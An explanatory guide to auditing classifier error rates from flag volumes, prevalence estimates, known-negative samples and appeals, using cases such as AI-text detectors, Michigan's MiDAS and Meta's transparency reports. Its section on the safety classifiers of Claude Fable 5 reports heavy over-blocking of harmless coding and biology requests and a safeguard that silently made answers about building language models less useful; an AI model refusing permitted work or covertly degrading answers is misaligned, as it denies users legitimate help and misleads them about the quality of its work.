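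Content reviewers often work under these conditions, especially on borderline cases. Suppose fake accounts on the invented network fall from 1% to 0.2%, or 20 of 10,000, while its system still flags 1% of accounts. The table shows what an auditor would conclude if reviewers checked every account.

| Reviewers' behaviour | Accounts they label fake | Measured prevalence | Apparent minimum share of false flags |
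|---|---|---|---|
| They keep their old standard | 20 | 0.2% | 80% |
| They also count 40 borderline accounts | 60 | 0.6% | 40% |
| They become stricter and miss 10 fakes | 10 | 0.1% | 90% |

If reviewers apply a broader standard over time, the fall in prevalence looks smaller than it was and some false flags are missed. If they apply a stricter one, the auditor will overstate both. Having several people review each account, as Twitter did, protects against individual mistakes but not against a change in standard that all the reviewers share.

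An auditor can detect drift by hiding the same borderline accounts in every batch and checking whether reviewers label them as they did before. Keeping the share of likely fakes in each batch roughly constant may help prevent drift. Telling reviewers after each case whether they were right is riskier, because it could make them too reluctant to label an account fake.

Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that people who label accounts for bot research expect far too many bots, partly because of news stories based on Botometer, and so mistake unusual humans for bots. In this way, a prevalence estimate can influence the labels that researchers later use to check it.

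### Reporting a range

When a definition is disputed, an auditor should give a separate estimate for each definition, with its own margin of error. Averaging the estimates would produce a figure that fits neither side's definition.

The 2022 review of Twitter research, for example, reports that published estimates of the share of spam accounts range from about 9% to 21%, and averages them to 12.5%, plus or minus 2 points. The studies used different methods and examined different accounts, so the narrow margin does not mean that the true share is probably between 10.5% and 14.5%.

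The rule of using the highest plausible prevalence applies here too, so a claim of error must hold under every definition the operator could reasonably defend. The claim of error against the network doesn't meet that standard, but the auditor can still report that at least 75% of flags are on accounts run by real people. Readers can then judge whether the network should be removing those accounts.

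### Required prevalence

An auditor can also avoid choosing a prevalence figure by calculating how common the class would have to be for the operator's flags to be acceptably precise. Precision is rπ/q, so for precision to be at least α:

π ≥ αq/r

Recall cannot exceed 100%, so prevalence must be at least αq. This minimum is called the required prevalence. If a system flags 5% of cases and at least half of its flags should be correct, the required prevalence is 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%. The table shows how the figure rises if recall is below 100%.

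| Minimum precision | Prevalence needed at 100% recall | At 80% recall | At 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 5.9% | 9.5% |

The calculation uses only the flag rate and a precision target, so the operator can't dismiss it by disputing an outside survey. The auditor can ask whether the operator believes that at least 2.5% of cases belong to the class, what definition it is using, and what evidence it has.

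If the operator says that prevalence is at least 2.5%, others can test that claim. If it can reach 2.5% only by counting cases that most people would not expect the classifier to target, the dispute is about how broadly the category is defined. If the operator says that prevalence is below 2.5%, it concedes that most of the classifier's flags are wrong.

On Turnitin's UK figures, 50% precision is possible only if AI mostly wrote at least 4.9% of the 2.1 million submissions, or about 103,000. If a university wanted 95% precision before acting on a score alone, the share would have to be at least 9.3%. Universities that rely on the scores should be able to explain why they believe the share is that high, and whether their figure refers to AI-written text or to misconduct.

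The result can be more striking when the flag rate is high. At least 25.9% of the German party followers, or about 135,000 accounts, would have to be social bots for half of Botometer's flags on them to be correct. Researchers defending those flags would have to explain why a search by hand found no social bots.

### Where required prevalence fails

An operator can meet almost any requirement by widening its definition. If "AI use" includes asking a chatbot to explain a concept, no plausible flag rate for student essays would look excessive. The auditor should therefore ask for the operator's definition before revealing the required figure.

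The operator may also support its answer with estimates from its own classifier, which can rise simply because the system flags more innocent cases.

Even if sound evidence shows that prevalence meets the requirement, the system could still be flagging the wrong cases.

People can also dispute the target, α. A hospital may accept many false alarms to catch one case of sepsis, while a student who faces expulsion would want nearly every flag to be correct. Choosing α means judging how much harm each kind of mistake does, and the people harmed may not be the ones who choose.

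The check is easy to pass when a system flags very few cases. At a flag rate of 0.1%, half of the flags can be correct as long as at least 0.05% of cases belong to the class. An outsider would need a very large, accurately labelled sample to show that prevalence is lower than that, so the system can be wrong about most of its flags and still pass.

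## Two comparisons that need no agreed prevalence

An auditor and an operator who cannot agree on prevalence may still agree that certain material contains no true cases, or that the number of true cases stayed the same in the week when the operator updated its system. Either fact lets them make a comparison without a prevalence figure.

### Running the classifier on known negatives

A known-negative sample contains no cases of the targeted class. An essay from 2015, for example, cannot contain text from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Prevalence in such a sample is zero, so the identity q = rπ + f(1 − π) reduces to q = f, and the share of the sample that is flagged equals the classifier's false positive rate.

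That rate limits how many flags on new material can be false. False flags make up f(1 − π) of all cases, which is never more than f, so they are at most f/q of all flags:

precision ≥ 1 − f/q

If a detector flags 1% of old essays and 20% of new ones, and its false positive rate has not changed, at least 95% of the new flags are correct. For a rare class, comparing flag volume with prevalence gives only an upper limit on precision, so it can show that a classifier's precision is low but not that it is high. A sample of known negatives, such as the old essays, can show that precision is high.

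Showing that most flags are false still requires a rough estimate of prevalence. The share of flags that are false is f(1 − π)/q, which changes little with π as long as the class is rare. On the invented social network, f is 3.2% and q is 4%, so between 77% and 81% of flags are false at any prevalence from 0% to 5%.

The two sides do have to agree on what counts as a negative. If researchers tested the network's system on accounts held by real people, they would have to leave out people who use pseudonyms. Otherwise, the network could dispute most of the flags.

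### AI-generated text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used known negatives to estimate how many web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, using 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Thirty of the snapshots date from before 2022, when there was very little AI-generated text online, so the team treated nearly all flags in those snapshots as false.

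The team used two detectors. Open Pangram, which learned from labelled examples of human and AI writing, scored every page. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to language models, scored only pages containing English. The team set both to flag 1% of human-written English text in a benchmark, but they flagged much more than 1% of the old web pages.

| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
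|---|---|---|
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English only, .com sites | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English only, .gov sites | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| English only, .edu sites | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

An auditor who relied on the benchmark's 1% would have underestimated open Pangram's false flags by a factor of more than four on English pages and 28 on bilingual ones. False flags clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates, rather than the writing, triggered the detector.

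To check whether the old pages contained any AI text, the team ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, on 20,100 of them. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of these pages, or 7.9%. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. On one benchmark of AI-written text, Pangram 4 missed 4% of the texts that open Pangram caught, so it would probably have flagged most of the 1,593 if a language model had written them.

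#### What a second detector adds

Together, detectors A and B sort pages into four groups: flagged by both, only by A, only by B, or by neither. The sizes of these groups give information that a single flag rate does not. Suppose a sample of 10,000 pages includes 2,000 with AI text. Detector A catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 5% of human pages. Detector B catches 50% and wrongly flags 3%.

| | AI pages | Human pages | Total |
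|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 700 | 12 | 712 |
| Only A flags | 700 | 388 | 1,088 |
| Only B flags | 300 | 228 | 528 |
| Neither flags | 300 | 7,372 | 7,672 |

A researcher sees only the totals, but knows both false positive rates from old pages. The first step is to subtract the flags that each detector would produce if all 10,000 pages were human:

- A flagged 1,800 pages, and 1,800 − 500 leaves a = 1,300.
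- B flagged 1,240 pages, and 1,240 − 300 leaves b = 940.
- Both flagged 712 pages, and 712 − 15 leaves m = 697.

With f₁ and f₂ as the false positive rates of A and B, the number of AI pages is:

a × b/(m − f₁b − f₂a) = 1,300 × 940/(697 − 47 − 39) = 2,000

The researcher did not need to know either detector's recall. If neither detector ever flagged a human page, the formula would reduce to the capture–recapture estimate for two overlapping lists. Like that estimate, it assumes independence, in this case between the two detectors' errors, and its result is too low if the same AI pages are easy for both detectors to catch.

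Visokay and colleagues tested the assumption that the two detectors' errors are independent. Among 1.77 million old pages containing English, both detectors flagged 5,278, and independent errors would have produced about 5,422 shared flags. Their false flags therefore coincided no more often than chance would predict. On AI-written text in one benchmark, both detectors caught 1,670 of 2,891 texts, more than the 1,512 expected from independent errors. This excess overlap biases the prevalence estimate downwards.

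The team's model is more elaborate than the formula. It lets false positive rates vary by language, text length, site type and how central the site is in the web's link network. It also estimates recall from benchmarks of AI-written text, allows the error rates to shift once after 2021, and weights the results to represent all eligible pages in the archive. The estimate for August 2026 was 23.6% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

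The second detector, Binoculars, added little. It caught between 34% and 73% of AI text in the benchmarks but flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that open Pangram flagged. The estimate therefore depends mainly on open Pangram and on how well benchmarks represent its recall. Its benchmark recall was only 36% for languages other than English, measured on text from 2023-era models.

#### What the uncorrected count would have shown

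Open Pangram flagged 7.9% of the 20,100 old pages as containing AI text, when the true share was close to zero. The table shows how the raw count would change later if the detector kept that false positive rate and caught 72% of AI pages, its recall on one English benchmark.

| True share of AI pages | Raw share flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 14.3% |
| 23.6% | 23.0% |

With these rates, the raw count would be nearly right in August 2026, because false flags and missed pages almost cancel. But it would rise by only 15 percentage points when the true rise was almost 24. The detector's lower recall in other languages would reduce the real raw count.

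### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) applied the same idea to 7,462 applications to a US public policy master's programme. Applicants submitted about five essays each between 2020 and 2025. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so the researchers treated the essays from 2020 to 2022 as human-written.

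The main measure was the share of applicants with at least one essay that the detector GPTZero labelled as AI-written with high confidence. This share was 0.7% in 2020, 0.5% in 2021 and 1.4% in 2022. It rose to 21.8% in 2023, 45.1% in 2024 and 56.1% in 2025, although from 2023 applicants had to attest that they had not used generative AI.

GPTZero and Pangram can also label an essay as a mixture of human and AI text. Counting these labels as flags increases the number of flags on both old and new essays. The last column of the table gives 1 − f/q, where f is the highest rate from the three early years.

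| What counts as a flag | Highest share of applicants flagged, 2020–2022 | Share flagged in 2025 | Minimum share of flagged applicants who used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: AI-written, high confidence | 1.4% | 56.1% | 97.5% |
| GPTZero: AI-written or mixed, any confidence | 6.8% | 75.6% | 91% |
| Pangram: AI-written | 0.5% | 45.9% | 99% |
| Pangram: AI-written or mixed | 11.9% | 63.0% | 81% |

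Even by the loosest measure, it is unlikely that most of the flagged applicants wrote without AI. But the old essays were written entirely by humans, so they cannot be used to measure how often a detector labels an essay "AI-written" when the applicant only polished it with a chatbot. The minimums therefore apply to any use of AI text, not to essays that AI mostly wrote.

The rates for single essays before ChatGPT were between 0.1% and 0.3% on the main measure. The rate per applicant was roughly five times as high, as one would expect if the false flags mostly fell on different people.

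### When old material differs from new

Both studies assume that a detector treats recent human writing much as it treated older human writing. This assumption can fail if people who read a lot of AI text start to write like it, or if websites change their templates. The detector's developer may also have trained it on the same older texts, which would make its false positive rate look lower than it is on new text.

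Small differences in how the essays are prepared can also matter. Isley and colleagues removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from the files before running the detectors. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An auditor who cleaned the new essays but not the old ones would have measured the wrong false positive rate.

A large increase in flags is hard to explain by drift in the false positive rate. For half of the applicants flagged in 2025 to be innocent, GPTZero's false positive rate per applicant would have had to rise from 1.4% to 28%. No plausible change in students' writing style would raise it that much in three years.

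The web estimate is more fragile. When Visokay and colleagues held the error rates fixed after 2021, the estimate for August 2026 rose to 27.7%, but the model fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial, they let the false positive rate drift gradually instead of shifting once. This fitted about as well as the single shift, but the final prevalence ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. A rising flag rate can mean more AI text or more false flags, and researchers cannot tell which from pages dated before 2022. The published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% does not include this uncertainty.

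An auditor can reduce the problem by finding recent known negatives, such as essays that students wrote by hand under supervision. These essays have their own bias, since people write differently in an exam room.

### Comparing volume before and after a change

When an operator replaces or retunes a system, the flag rate can change even though the population does not. If prevalence π stays the same, the identity gives:

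change in flag rate = (change in r) × π + (change in f) × (1 − π)

A jump in volume therefore means that the new system catches more true cases, wrongly flags more innocent ones, or both. An auditor can limit the contribution of better detection without knowing π. Suppose the new system flags k times as many cases as the old one, whose recall was r₀. The old system cannot have caught more true cases than it flagged, so the total number of true cases is at most the old number of flags divided by r₀. Dividing that by the new number of flags gives:

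precision of the new system ≤ 1/(k × r₀)

The table applies this to a fivefold increase.

| Recall of the old system | Highest possible precision of the new one |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | 100% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% |

If a new system produces five times as many flags as the old one, they can all be correct only if the old system missed at least 80% of true cases. An operator who defends the increase must therefore admit that its previous system was very poor. An earlier claim that the old system caught half of all true cases would imply that at least 60% of the new system's flags are false.

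Michigan's unemployment agency saw a jump of about this size. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, an automated system that checked claimants' records for discrepancies and could decide that someone had committed fraud without an employee reviewing the case. The number of people suspected of fraud rose about fivefold. The agency stopped making fully automated decisions in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%.

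The volume alone would have been a good reason to investigate, but it could not have established the 93% figure. An outsider who assumed that the old procedure caught all fraud would have concluded that at least 80% of the new accusations were false, while one who assumed it caught only a fifth could not have shown that any were false. The 93% also covers only decisions that MiDAS made on its own, not all the accusations the agency made in that period.

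Several other changes can look like a change in error rates:

- **Backlog:** A new system may search old cases that its predecessor never examined. Volume then rises at first and falls once the backlog is gone, even if every flag is correct.
- **Definition:** An operator may widen its rule on the same day that it updates its software.
- **Behaviour:** People may stop doing what the system flags, or go elsewhere. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. If such users leave, interventions become rarer without any improvement in the classifier.

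The comparison is cleanest when the old and new systems run on the same stored cases, which avoids most of these problems. Prevalence is then the same for both systems, whatever its value.

### The safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

When the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 trigger a fallback, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch on 9 June 2026). Readers cannot tell from the published ceiling of 5% of sessions how many of these fallbacks were unnecessary. Tests on known negatives (requests that should not be flagged) and before-and-after comparisons provide more evidence, but neither settles the dispute between Anthropic and its critics.

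#### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic mainly argues that harmful and beneficial requests can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also argues that malicious users know how to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

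Anthropic presents evidence that the risk is new. In one test, models of Fable 5's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. According to the company, they outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. The ability is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that for cybersecurity, the company made its safety margin of probably harmless requests much larger than in any earlier launch so that fewer harmful requests would get through. For biology, the company started with a very broad classifier because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

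The reasoning follows from a simple calculation. Suppose an operator considers a missed harmful request to be C times as bad as a false flag. Flagging a request that has a probability p of being harmful is worthwhile if:

p × C > 1 − p, or p > 1/(C + 1)

If C is 999, the operator should flag any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. About 999 in every 1,000 flagged requests just above that threshold would be harmless. Very low precision can therefore be deliberate, and someone who objects to it has to argue that C is too high or that the classifier could better separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

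#### What the critics objected to

Some complaints were about how many harmless requests the classifiers diverted, and others were about what Anthropic had decided to restrict. The documentation for the new models described a safeguard that would recognise requests aimed at developing advanced language models and make the answers less useful without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported strong opposition from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic.

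Anthropic apologised within days of the launch, acknowledging that it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make these interventions visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should drop this category of restrictions. A more accurate classifier would not address that objection, which concerns the breadth of the restrictions.

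Hidden interventions also make volume a poor measure, because users cannot count restrictions they do not know about. When an operator makes these restrictions visible, users observe more of them even if the classifier flags the same requests.

#### Benchmarks as known negatives

Independent testers supplied something close to a known-negative sample. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model in June because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

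The testers were measuring the model's abilities and did not intend harm. If the classifiers are meant to stop malicious people, all these fallbacks were false flags. But Anthropic designed the classifiers to respond to the content of a request, since they cannot identify who will use the answer. A virology exam question may fall within the rule even when an examiner asks it. A benchmark that tests restricted skills is therefore a known-negative sample under the critics' definition but not under Anthropic's.

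Routine programming is a better test because Anthropic considers it harmless. The company withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

BridgeMind, a benchmark project, ran its coding tests on the model before the suspension and again the day after the model returned. The blog Rentier Digital relayed the results.

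| Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 |
| Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) | 73.6 | 38.4 |
| Resistance to making things up | 75.9 | 61.7 |

In the later run, the classifiers diverted 9 of 12 TypeScript debugging tasks. BridgeMind scored each diverted task as zero because Fable 5 had not produced the answer. Most of the fall in the debugging score therefore reflects diverted tasks, not a less capable model.

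This result combines both comparisons, because the tasks were harmless by Anthropic's own standard and using the same test suite twice kept the population fixed. If the 12 tasks were typical of the debugging work such tests represent, the false positive rate was 75%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 43% to 95%. Benchmark tasks may also resemble security work more than most people's debugging does.

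A rate this high is consistent with the company's figure for all sessions. If 4% of sessions involved similar debugging and the classifiers diverted 75% of them, those diversions would add only three percentage points to the overall fallback rate.

#### What the 85% cut shows

Suppose Anthropic's biology classifier produced 1,000 biology fallbacks before its August update and produces 150 on the same requests after it. Whether the other 850 were mistakes depends on which rule applies.

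| Rule for what the classifier should catch | Status of the 850 fallbacks that disappeared |
|---|---|
| Almost all biology, as at launch | Mostly correct when they occurred |
| Harmful and dual-use research, as in August | Unnecessary, apart from any that the new classifier now misses |
| Only requests from people who intend harm | Almost all unnecessary, as are many of the remaining 150 |

The cut is good evidence that the old rule was too broad, because Anthropic had blocked far more than it later considered necessary. After the change, people could ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms with far fewer interruptions. The classifier still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that the model is not yet usable for professional biology research. A drug developer could reasonably complain that the new rule is also too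 broad, though Anthropic could answer that it is setting up verified access for such people.

The 85% is a poor measure of error, even if everyone accepts the August rule, because all three situations in the table would produce it.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old fallbacks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Of these, covered by the August rule | 150 | 30 | 250 |
| New fallbacks | 150 | 150 | 150 |
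| Of these, covered by the August rule | 150 | 30 | 150 |
| Precision of the old classifier | 15% | 3% | 25% |
| Precision of the new classifier | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Covered requests that the new classifier no longer catches | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In the first situation, the new classifier makes no errors on these requests. In the second, four-fifths of its fallbacks are still false. In the third, it makes no false flags but misses 40% of the requests the old one rightly caught. Anthropic expects some false positives to remain but has not given a rate for them.

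Labelling a fairly small number of requests could tell these situations apart. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to help find false positives, so it could run both classifiers on the same stored requests. Reviewers would then label a random sample of the requests that only the old classifier flagged, and a random sample of the requests that the new one flagged. If about 12% of the first sample fell under the August rule, that would suggest the third situation. If only a fifth of the second sample fell under it, that would suggest the second situation.

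## Carrying out the audit and reporting the result

Anthropic can label its own stored requests, but an outside auditor usually has to start with published figures and ask the operator for the rest.

### The steps in order

1. Write down the definition of the class, the dates to cover, and the lowest and highest plausible prevalence. Do this before looking at the flag volume, because an auditor who picks the range afterwards can pick the result.
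2. Ask the operator how many distinct cases its system examined, how many it flagged, and how many flags were repeats. Also ask for the rule in force, the dates of any changes to the rule or threshold, and the same counts for each group of interest.
3. Convert the flag rate and prevalence to the same unit, population, period and definition.
4. Compare the two ranges. If the lowest plausible flag rate is above the highest plausible prevalence, the minimum share of false flags is 1 − (highest π)/(lowest q). If the highest flag rate is below the lowest prevalence, the minimum share of missed cases is 1 − (highest q)/(lowest π).
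5. Repeat the calculation under the operator's own definition, and for each group.
6. Send the calculation to the operator before publishing it. The operator may point out that it counts something differently.
7. Publish the result with every input, so that readers can redo it with other figures.

Each outcome permits only one kind of claim.

| Comparison | Outcome | Wording the auditor can use |
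|---|---|---|
| Lowest flag rate is above highest prevalence | Overreach shown | "At least X% of flags were on cases outside this definition." |
| Highest flag rate is below lowest prevalence | Under-detection shown | "The system missed at least Y% of the cases in this definition." |
| The ranges overlap | Nothing shown | "These figures do not show whether the system flags too much or too little." |

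If the first result holds under the operator's own definition, the extra flags are errors. If it holds only under a narrower definition, the extra flags may come from errors, the operator's broader definition, or both. The system may still be overreaching if the audit finds under-detection or if the ranges overlap.

### An example from start to finish

Suppose an online marketplace announces that it took 72,000 actions against counterfeit goods between January and March, and a consumer group wants to know whether the marketplace removes too many genuine items.

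The group decides to count a listing as counterfeit only if the item is a fake. It records 1,000 random listings as sellers post them, before the system can remove any, and has experts examine the items without knowing which ones the system flagged. The experts find 20 fakes and cannot decide about another five. Allowing for sampling error, the group estimates that prevalence is between 1.2%, the low end if none of the five are fakes, and 3.7%, the high end if all five are.

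The marketplace then explains that sellers posted 1,000,000 listings in those months and that 12,000 of its actions were repeats, so it flagged 60,000 distinct listings, or 6%. At the highest plausible prevalence, 37,000 listings were fakes, so at least 23,000 of the removals, or 38%, were of genuine items. If the group had used all 72,000 actions, it would have put that share at 49%. With the central prevalence estimate of 2%, it would have claimed 67%, which may be true but is not proved by its data.

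The marketplace objects that its rule also bans branded goods without proof of purchase. The experts recheck the same 1,000 listings and find that 60 break this wider rule.

| Definition | Plausible prevalence | Flag rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 1.2% to 3.7% | 6% | At least 38% of flags fall outside the definition |
| The marketplace's rule | 4.6% to 7.7% | 6% | Nothing shown |

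The group can report, "At least 38% of the listings the marketplace removed were not fakes. The figures do not show how many removals broke the marketplace's own rule." It can't report that the system makes mistakes 38% of the time.

### Reading a sample of the flags

The main alternative is to draw flagged cases at random and have people check them. The share they confirm is an estimate of precision, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the precision and n is the number of flags sampled.

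| True precision | Margin with 100 flags | Margin with 400 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±9.8 points | ±4.9 points |
| 80% | ±7.8 points | ±3.9 points |
| 90% | ±5.9 points | ±2.9 points |

The margins of error on precision barely depend on the total number of flags or on how rare the class is. A sample of 400 labels is plenty for a useful estimate of precision, while estimating a prevalence of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000.

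Suppose the marketplace lets the consumer group check 100 random removals, and the experts find 30 fakes, 55 genuine items without proof of purchase, and 15 listings that break no rule. Between 60% and 79% of all removals would then be of genuine items, well above the 38% minimum. This sample takes only a tenth as many labels, and the group can also use it to estimate the marketplace's error rate under its own rule, which the volume check did not measure. That estimate is 15%, with a range of about 9% to 24%.

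The main difficulty is getting access to the data. The auditor needs a complete list of flags to sample from, or at least control over the sampling, because an operator who picks the cases can leave out the embarrassing ones. The flagged content must still exist, and the auditor must be allowed to read it, which is a serious obstacle with medical records or private conversations. The sample should also cover the whole period being audited. A bug more than doubled Meta's false positives very briefly in late 2025, and a sample from any other week would have missed it. Labellers also make mistakes, so Meta may have two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement.

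A sample of flags contains no missed cases, so it cannot replace a sample of all traffic if the auditor also wants to know recall.

The volume check is worth doing first when the operator refuses access, when privacy rules prevent outsiders from reading the flags, or when an auditor must decide which of dozens of systems to examine first. It also takes little work if someone has already published a suitable prevalence estimate. If there is no such estimate and the operator offers access, the auditor should skip the volume check and start with the sample.

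Meta's engineers work in a similar order, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). After launching an automated tool, they monitor how many actions it takes, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. If an AI tool's numbers look abnormal, they send a sample of its recent decisions to human reviewers, or withdraw the tool if it is clearly broken.

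### Why successful appeals are a biased measure

Operators often publish the results of appeals, but these are a poor substitute for a random sample because users decide whether to appeal, and those who do are not typical.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. Users appeal 20% of the mistaken removals and 5% of the correct ones, which makes 200 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones. If reviewers grant 160 of the justified appeals and none of the unjustified ones, about 25% of appeals succeed and the platform reverses 1.6% of its removals. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 10%.

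Facebook's figures for the European Union in the first half of 2025 show how much the two measures can differ. The percentages here are calculated from Meta's counts and are approximate because some appeals concern removals from an earlier period.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of removals restored on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
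| All reasons | 23.8 million | 9% | 35% | 3.3% |
| Spam | 10.9 million | 4% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 3% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 21% | 12% | 2.5% |

Nearly every appeal against a cybersecurity removal succeeded, while only one in eight appeals against a hateful conduct removal did. Yet Facebook restored the same share of removals in both categories. People appealed hateful conduct removals eight times as often, perhaps because many objected to the rule itself. An outsider can't tell from these numbers which category had more mistakes.

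Random sampling gives a different answer from both measures. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about 9% of Facebook's removals were wrong. That figure is global and a year more recent, but if it had also held for the EU in early 2025, about 2.1 million removals there would have been mistakes, nearly three times the number that users got reversed.

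Even the restored share is not a strict minimum for errors. Meta warns that some restorations do not correct an error and that some errors never lead to a restoration. An operator can also reduce the number of successful appeals by making the appeals process harder to find.

Reversal rates on appeal can't be applied to decisions that nobody appealed, even when the totals are large. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission, and independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed. People who take a dispute to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most. A sudden rise in successful appeals is still a good reason to draw a sample.

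### How an operator can pass while overreaching

#### Matching the threshold to the expected prevalence

If the marketplace knows that the consumer group will use 3.7% as its highest prevalence estimate, it can raise its threshold until it removes 37,000 listings. If 16,000 of those are fakes, 57% of the removed listings are still for genuine items, but the volume check doesn't detect these errors.

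The group can make this harder by requesting flag volumes from before it announced the audit, along with the dates of all threshold changes. Checking a sample of flags or testing the classifier on known negatives would expose the problem directly.

#### Merging or splitting flags

The marketplace could also split its 60,000 removals into three categories, such as "counterfeit", "misleading branding" and "unverified goods". With 20,000 removals each, every category would have a flag rate of 2%, which is below the highest estimated prevalence of fakes. Or the marketplace could combine counterfeits with spam. If 10% of listings are spam and it catches few of them, the combined total will make it look as if the marketplace removes too little.

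Changing the unit can also make the flag rate look lower. If the 60,000 listings belong to only 9,000 sellers, an operator can report "9,000 enforcement cases" next to a million listings and appear to have a flag rate of 0.9%.

Some of these changes are innocent, but they still affect the comparison. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content in the EU in the first half of 2025. The figure for the second half was 112 million, which included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026). Facebook counts posts it demotes, or makes less visible, separately from posts it removes. In the first half of 2025 it demoted 9.0 million items in the EU as fact-checked misinformation, which an auditor who looked only at removals would have missed.

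The auditor should ask for counts of every kind of restriction, list the kinds included in the total, and add up the counts under every heading that could contain the targeted class.

#### Redefining the class

If the marketplace renames its category "counterfeit or unverified goods", prevalence rises to about 6% and matches the flag rate, even though the marketplace still removes the same items. The auditor can then label one sample under the old and new definitions and publish both results.

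Measured prevalence can change even when the written rule stays the same. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers work, which altered how they labelled the samples. An auditor who compared flags from before the change with prevalence from after it would have allowed for about 50% more correct flags than one who used the earlier prevalence.

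### Checking each group separately

The total number of flags can match prevalence even if the classifier treats two groups very differently. Suppose the invented social network has 5,000 English-speaking and 5,000 Portuguese-speaking accounts, and 1% of each group is fake.

| | English | Portuguese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Fake accounts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
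| Flags | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Flag rate | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1% |
| What the comparison shows | At least 40 fakes missed | At least 40 false flags | Nothing |

At least 44% of the network's flags on Portuguese speakers are false, and it misses at least 80% of the English-speaking fakes. The total number of flags still exactly equals the number of fakes because the excess flags on Portuguese speakers offset the shortfall among English speakers.

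The auditor needs a separate prevalence estimate for each group. If the classifier flagged two groups at different rates and the auditor assumed the same prevalence for both, a real difference in behaviour could look like bias. Splitting a sample in half also makes the margin of error for each half about 40% wider than for the full sample. An auditor who calculates 95% intervals for 24 languages should expect about one of them to miss the true value by chance, so a surprising result in a single language calls for a second sample.

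Error indicators vary by language. For each official EU language, Meta published the share of automated actions on ordinary Facebook posts that it later reversed. This share ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, and was 23.1% in Italian. Meta's headline rate was 4.1%, lower than the rate for any of the 24 languages, because it covered a different mix of content across both Facebook and Instagram. Since these rates depend on restorations, the high Italian rate may mean that Meta made more mistakes in Italian or that Italian speakers appealed more often.

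### What operators have to publish

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), which sets the Digital Services Act's reporting template, requires online services to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated moderation system separately. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by official EU language. Most small companies do not have to file these reports.

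The instructions for these fields are flawed because they specify accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", even though recall depends on the violations that a system failed to remove. Among removed items alone, recall is always 100% and accuracy equals precision. The template also has no field for how many items a provider tested or how many were violations, which helps explain why the platforms' test sets seem so different.

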